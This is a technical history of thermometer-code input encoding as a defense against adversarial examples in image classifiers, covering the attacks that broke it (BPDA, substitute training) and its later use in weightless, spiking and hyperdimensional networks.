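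Most pixel values have two buckets within reach. The gap between their random starting scores has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If one score rises by 0.07 and the other falls by 0.07, the attack closes a gap of 0.14. Only about 8 percent of pairs start that close together, and in half of those the more harmful bucket is already ahead, so the attack can correct about 4 percent of the choices. LS-PGA would therefore raise the share of correct choices from the 50 percent expected by chance to 54 percent at most. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it increases the top bucket's lead without changing which bucket is on top.

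In the linear model from the previous section, an attacker who chose every direction correctly could shift the total by 4.8, while random changes typically shifted it by 0.09. An attacker who chose correctly 54 percent of the time would shift it by about 0.4. This would fit the CIFAR-10 results, where LS-PGA did a fair amount of damage to a network with no adversarial training, but far less than BPDA did. It would also mean that adversarial training had mostly exposed the model to something close to random noise.

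But some evidence points the other way. Buckman's team reported that LS-PGA was stronger than their other attack, DGA, which moves every value straight to the bucket that looks most harmful. An attack that barely improves on chance should have lost that comparison. Perhaps the experiments used a larger step than the printed one, in which case the calculation does not apply. Or DGA may have been weak for a separate reason, such as the reversed subtraction in its printed formula, if the program contained the same mistake.

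The team's check on step size is inconclusive because they ran it on MNIST, where adversarial training already worked well with plain inputs and even a stronger attack might have succeeded only slightly more often.

Whichever explanation is right, Buckman and colleagues had designed an attack specifically for their own defense, as Athalye and colleagues urged everyone to do. The problem was that they then relied on that attack both to train the model and to evaluate it.

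### The other defenses at the same conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, including thermometer coding. They selected defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which excluded two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defense | What spoils the gradient | Test set | Limit on the change | Accuracy left (percent) |
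|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer coding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005* | 0 |
| Detecting unusual distances to neighboring examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5 |
| Dropping neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0 |
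| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005* | 55 |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training, which reuses examples made on an earlier model | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15 |

*\*An average over the whole image, not a limit on each pixel value.*

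The rows are not a ranking, because the test sets and the limits both differ greatly in difficulty. For defenses that could be combined with adversarial training, the table gives the result without it. Athalye and colleagues counted six defenses as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken.

BPDA also worked against several of the other defenses. Against PixelDefend, the attackers treated the whole cleaning process as if it had a slope of 1. Against the randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random choices.

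They could not reduce the accuracy of either form of adversarial training below what had been claimed for it. Mądry's team had already tested for all the warning signs. The cascade method kept only 15 percent accuracy, at a smaller ε, but its developers had reported about the same figure using a strong attack.

### An attack that did not need to know about the code

In October 2018, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller at the University of Colorado Boulder broke the adversarially trained thermometer model in another way. Their paper, *Stochastic Substitute Training*, assumes an attacker who doesn't know the model's weights or even that it has a defense. The attacker can only submit images and read the raw score that the model gives each class.

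Their method trains an ordinary network, which has usable gradients, to copy the target model. The attacker adds random noise of various strengths to the images, submits them to the target and records its scores. The copy is trained to reproduce those scores by minimizing the average squared difference between its scores and the target's. The attacker then follows the copy's gradients to alter an image, checks each attempt on the target, and adjusts the attack to look for a smaller change or a more confident mistake.

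The noise probably explains why this works on a thermometer code. Even the weakest of the four noise schedules that Hashemi and colleagues used went up to 16/255, or 0.063, about the width of one bucket in a 16-level code. Noise of that size moves many values across thresholds, so the recorded scores show which directions make the model perform worse.

The attack targeted the model that Athalye's team had trained. It used four copies, each trained on eight noisy versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, and succeeded on all 100 images tried, taking 69 seconds per image. With a single copy, it succeeded on 96 to 99 percent but needed larger changes.

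Hashemi and colleagues set no limit on the change to each pixel, and any model should fail when the attacker has no limit, so their result does not show that the model's robust accuracy was 0 percent rather than 30. They measured the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 values. This averaged 2.79, whereas changing every value by 8/255, the usual ε, gives about 1.74. The average successful change was thus about 1.6 times as large as the usual limit allows, equivalent to changing every value by 0.05.

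They also tried two black-box attacks on the same model, and both did badly. The first built a copy of the model using only its predicted labels. This attack fooled the model on 1 percent of images at ε = 8/255 and on 69 percent at 64/255, when people could no longer recognize the images. The second transferred adversarial examples from four ordinary networks and fooled the model on at most 39 percent of images, even with changes far larger than 2.79.

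The transferred examples in the original defense paper had been much more effective, lowering accuracy from 89.88 to 67.96 percent at the usual ε. They came from an adversarially trained network, which may be why they worked on an adversarially trained target. If Buckman's team had used one of the weaker black-box attacks instead, the clearest warning sign in their tables would not have appeared.

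## 2018 to 2026: later tests, and what the code is used for now

BPDA broke the thermometer defense but did not settle whether dividing pixel values into levels can ever protect a classifier. Three months later, in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) concluded that it can, provided the pixel values already fall into tight, widely separated groups, as they do in images of handwritten digits but not in photographs.

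### Why rounding helps with digits but not photographs

Before passing an image to the network, Chen and colleagues replaced each pixel value with the nearest entry on a list of permitted values. If the list is short, the permitted values are far apart, so an attacker can push few pixels from one value to another, but the image loses detail. A longer list keeps more detail but lets the attacker push most pixels to a different permitted value.

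MNIST largely avoids the trade-off because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so two values are enough. At ε = 0.3, rounding each pixel to black or white raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0 to 75 percent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered digits by less than half a percentage point. The 16-level thermometer code had given no protection on MNIST without adversarial training. With 16 levels, an attacker with the same ε can push a black pixel past four thresholds.

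Chen and colleagues also proved that some digits were safe. They listed the values that each pixel could take after an attack and rounding, ran the network on every combination, and certified the digit if the network was always right. With an adversarially trained network, they certified 96.43 percent of test digits at ε = 0.1, compared with 94.18 percent for the best earlier method. But each extra pixel that an attack can push across the rounding boundary doubles the number of combinations. At ε = 0.3, over 95 percent of the digits had too many combinations to check, so the improvement to 75 percent was measured against one attack and is not guaranteed against others.

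Rounding pixel values leaves an attacker far more options in photographs than in handwritten digits. In the median MNIST digit, an attacker could change the rounded value of only 47 of the 784 pixels. In the median CIFAR-10 photograph, even after rounding to 300 colors chosen to suit the data, the attacker could still choose from about 300²⁷⁶ images.

The experiments supported this. Under attack at the usual ε of 0.031, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.5 percent accuracy without rounding and 47.1 percent with 16 levels per color value. Choosing the permitted colors by how often they occur, or with a clustering algorithm, did no better. Continuing the adversarial training on rounded images gave 47.2 percent. This last test is close to the experiment that Athalye's team did not report, in which a discretized network is trained against a strong attack, but it used rounded numbers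 instead of thermometer codes.

Chen and colleagues applied their argument to thermometer coding too, because an attacker can reach the same levels however the network receives them. The code therefore can't filter out small changes. This doesn't fully settle whether it can work as a defense, because Chen's team assumed a network whose decisions were already fragile, whereas Buckman's team had hoped that training on the code would produce a less fragile one.

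### The 2019 guidelines and today's best defense

Goodfellow, a co-inventor of the thermometer defense, later joined Carlini and Athalye, who had helped break it, in writing a guide to testing defenses. The guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and to design attacks specifically against it. It also recommends trying at least one attack that uses no gradients, testing adversarial examples transferred from a similar model, and considering BPDA for any step without a usable gradient.

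Some of the advice applies exactly to the thermometer case. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, and recommend checking that transferred examples succeed less often than white-box attacks. They also ask researchers to release their code. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them.

The 79 percent robust accuracy originally reported for thermometer coding on CIFAR-10 would still be a record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the usual ε. That network keeps about 74 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one based on random search. It was still trained with adversarial training, but it is much larger than earlier networks and used a very large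 number of computer-generated training images. Five other networks, from 2020 to 2023, scored between 63 and 66 percent in the March 2026 snapshot used by *Auto-ART* (2026).

### Networks that can read only bits

Weightless networks need a thermometer code or some other way to turn numbers into bits, because their units are lookup tables addressed by bits. Ordinary networks rarely need one, since they accept numbers directly.

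The best-known weightless design is WiSARD, which went on sale in 1984. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (Susskind, Arora and colleagues, 2022) explains that it has a separate set of tables for each class. Each table reads n randomly assigned input bits, joins them into an address, and looks up one of 2ⁿ entries, all of which start at 0. To learn from a picture of a 3, the program sets the addressed entry to 1 in each table belonging to class 3. To classify a new picture, it counts how many tables in each class return a 1 and picks the class with the most. One pass through the training data is enough, since setting an entry to 1 again changes nothing.

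A single table cannot generalize. It returns 0 for any address it did not receive in training, even one that differs from a training address by a single bit, and the network then has to rely on its other tables. A small change in a number should therefore disturb as few tables as possible. A step from level 7 to level 8 flips four bits in ordinary binary and can disturb four tables in each class. In a thermometer code, the same step flips one bit and disturbs only one table in each class if each bit goes to one table. Binary bits also differ greatly in importance. Susskind and colleagues point out that the lowest bit of an 8-bit number is essentially noise, so some tables would receive useless inputs.

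Their own network, BTHOWeN (pronounced "Beethoven"), spaces its thresholds unevenly, because evenly spaced ones can waste bits on values that seldom occur. It takes each input's mean and standard deviation from the training data, assumes a bell curve, and places t thresholds so that they divide the curve into t + 1 equally likely parts. Three thresholds, for example, would lie at the mean and at 0.67 standard deviations above and below it. On MNIST, this reduced the average error by 12.9 percent compared with even spacing.

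BTHOWeN also replaces the large tables with Bloom filters, which are compact memories that return a 1 for every stored pattern and occasionally for one that was never stored. After training, it discards patterns that occurred too rarely. Across nine datasets, it made 41 percent fewer errors on average than Bloom WiSARD, the previous best weightless network, with models about half the size. Bloom WiSARD neither used thermometer coding nor removed rare patterns, so thermometer coding accounts for only part of the improvement.

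Such networks are attractive mainly for their low energy use. On a small programmable chip, the medium-sized BTHOWeN model classified MNIST digits with 94.3 percent accuracy, using 184 nanojoules per digit. A small conventional network reached 94.6 percent but used 1,133 nanojoules. The largest BTHOWeN model reached 95.2 percent, but it needed a bigger chip and used 2,597 nanojoules, or 696 with a wider data connection.

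Members of the same team have since developed differentiable weightless networks (2024), which learn their tables with approximate gradients, and hybrid weightless networks (2025). Researchers still study BTHOWeN and have found a serious drawback in its bell-curve thresholds.

### Thermometer codes under attack again

If no pixel crosses a threshold, a weightless network's input does not change at all. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, examined how much protection this gives. They began by counting the thresholds that an attacker can reach:

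H(x) = the number of thresholds τ, over all pixels j, for which |xⱼ − τ| ≤ ε.

An attack within ε can change at most H(x) bits, one for each threshold within ε of a pixel's value. If the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and ε is 0.07, pixel values of 0.34 and 0.74 are each within ε of one threshold, so an attack can change at most two bits. An image with no pixel values within ε of a threshold is safe from these attacks because none of its bits can change.

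For WiSARD with exact tables, Coutinho and colleagues also derived a guarantee for images with some exposed bits. Let q be the number of tables in each class that read at least one exposed bit. At worst, the correct class loses q votes and its closest rival gains q, so the prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than 2q votes.

They do not report how many images this guarantee covers, but a rough calculation suggests very few at the ε of 0.15 used in some of their attacks. Their standard MNIST model has 50 tables per class, each reading 48 of the 3,136 input bits. About 10 percent of pixels, or 81 per image, can change code at this ε. If the bits that can change are scattered at random, they feed into about 36 of each class's 50 tables. The correct class would then have to lead by more than 72 votes, but it can receive at most 50.

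Before trying any attack, the researchers randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at every pixel. WiSARD, with evenly spaced thresholds, stayed at about 95 percent accuracy. BTHOWeN's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 10.1 percent, no better than guessing. When they gave BTHOWeN evenly spaced thresholds and changed nothing else, it scored 94.2 percent on clean digits and 94.3 percent on noisy ones.

The bell-curve method fails here because it packs thresholds tightly around the mean of any pixel that varies little. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, all four thresholds of a 4-bit code lie between 0.75 and 0.85, so a pixel that rises from 0.75 to 0.85 changes from 0000 to 1111. On average, the noise flipped 613 of BTHOWeN's 4,704 input bits with bell-curve thresholds and 52 with evenly spaced ones.

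Coutinho and colleagues then attacked WiSARD with simulated annealing, a search that needs only the model's class scores. It picks a random pixel, moves it just across a neighboring threshold, and keeps the change if it makes the correct class score worse. It sometimes keeps unhelpful changes to avoid getting stuck. The square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image could not exceed 3.

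They also trained an ordinary network to imitate WiSARD's scores, used gradients to make adversarial examples against the imitation at ε = 0.15, and tested those examples on WiSARD. The last column of the table is for MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM. It shows what share of the examples that fooled the imitation also fooled WiSARD.

| Bits per pixel | Black pixels the search can push across a threshold | Search success (percent) | Transfer success (percent) |
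|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 62.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 81 | 75.5 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 225 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 441 | 95.0 | 39.7 |

The second column follows from the limit on the search. With b evenly spaced thresholds, pushing a black pixel across the lowest one takes a change of 1/(b + 1), so a limit of 3 allows 9(b + 1)² such changes. Finer codes let the attacker flip many more bits with the same total change. They brought almost no benefit, since accuracy on clean digits stayed between 94.5 and 95.0 percent.

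In 2018, Buckman's team mistakenly inferred robustness from the failure of a weak attack. Coutinho and colleagues mostly avoid this error because they mainly report vulnerability, which a successful attack proves even if the method is crude. Their finding that coarse codes are safer is less certain, because a better attack might narrow the gap.

Both attacks appear to have been weak. When a change increases the correct class's lead, the annealing search still accepts it with probability exp(−E/T), where E is the increase as a share of all votes. With the published settings, T starts at 10 and is still about 0.07 at the 5,000th and last step. If the classes have 100 votes between them, a change that increases the lead by two votes has a 74 percent chance of being accepted at that step. The search is therefore close to a random walk across thresholds, and 62 percent is probably an underestimate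 of how often a 1-bit model can be fooled.

The imitation network was trained only on unaltered digits, whereas Hashemi, Cusack and Keller had used noisy images to learn how their target responded near its thresholds. Going from 4 to 6 bits raises the share of pixels that can cross a threshold from 10 to 100 percent, because the lowest threshold drops to 0.143, low enough for black pixels to cross. Yet the success rate of transferred single-step FGSM examples rose only from 21 to 24 percent.

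Coutinho and colleagues call direct white-box gradient attacks "not applicable" because lookup tables have no gradients. Thermometer codes have no useful gradients either, but BPDA got around that by substituting a smooth approximation. An attacker could try the same with the tables, or read them to find which bits to change to take the most votes from the correct class. Coutinho and colleagues tried neither, so their study does not meet the 2019 guidelines, which call for attacks with full access to the model.

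The researchers also tested WiSARD models for intrusion detection on three public datasets of network traffic. Transferred FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 lowered standard WiSARD's accuracy by 36 points on average, and random changes of the same size lowered it by 24. Accuracy could be misleading, because in one task Bloom WiSARD's average accuracy rose by 18 points under these changes while it labeled 88 percent of malicious traffic as normal. The 88 percent includes traffic the model would have missed without the changes. Attackers may also be unable to produce the altered records in practice, since the researchers changed the model's inputs without enforcing the rules that real traffic follows.

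### Spiking networks, Tsetlin machines and hyperdimensional computing

The units of a spiking network communicate by brief pulses. A thermometer code can deliver a number in one time step, with one pulse per bit, but large ranges need many pulses at once. In *Beyond the Hamming Cliff*, Davies, Aitsam and colleagues (2026) compared codes for 256 values on SpiNNaker, a computer built for such networks. They measured how well the Hamming distance between two codes tracked the difference between the numbers. The thermometer code had a perfect rank correlation of 1.000 but needed 255 bits, the most that SpiNNaker reliably accepts at once by default. Binary needed 8 bits and scored 0.323. A hybrid code used thermometer bits for the rough position and a few more bits for the position within each block of eight values. It scored 0.990 with 34 bits.

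Tsetlin machines learn logical rules from true-or-false inputs, such as "this pixel is brighter than 0.5". In *CRISP*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained 256 of them to reproduce the on-off states of a neural network's last hidden layer. On SVHN, the machines matched 85.7 percent of the states with one thermometer bit per color value, 80.0 percent with two and 83.8 percent with four. Four bits took 4.5 times as long to run as one. But the paper's formula for longer codes always leaves the last bit at 0, so the 2-bit code holds no more information than the 1-bit code. The drop of almost six points between them must therefore come from the training, not from finer levels.

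Hyperdimensional computing represents each item as a very long row of bits, often 10,000, and compares items by Hamming distance. A thermometer code stretched to this length can represent quantities. With 11 levels, each step up switches on another 1,000 bits, so the nearest level is still correct after any 499 bits flip. To record which quantity a number belongs to, a program can combine the number's code with a random row of bits for that quantity by exclusive-or, which flips the code wherever the random row has a 1. Combining two codes with the same row doesn't change the distance between them.
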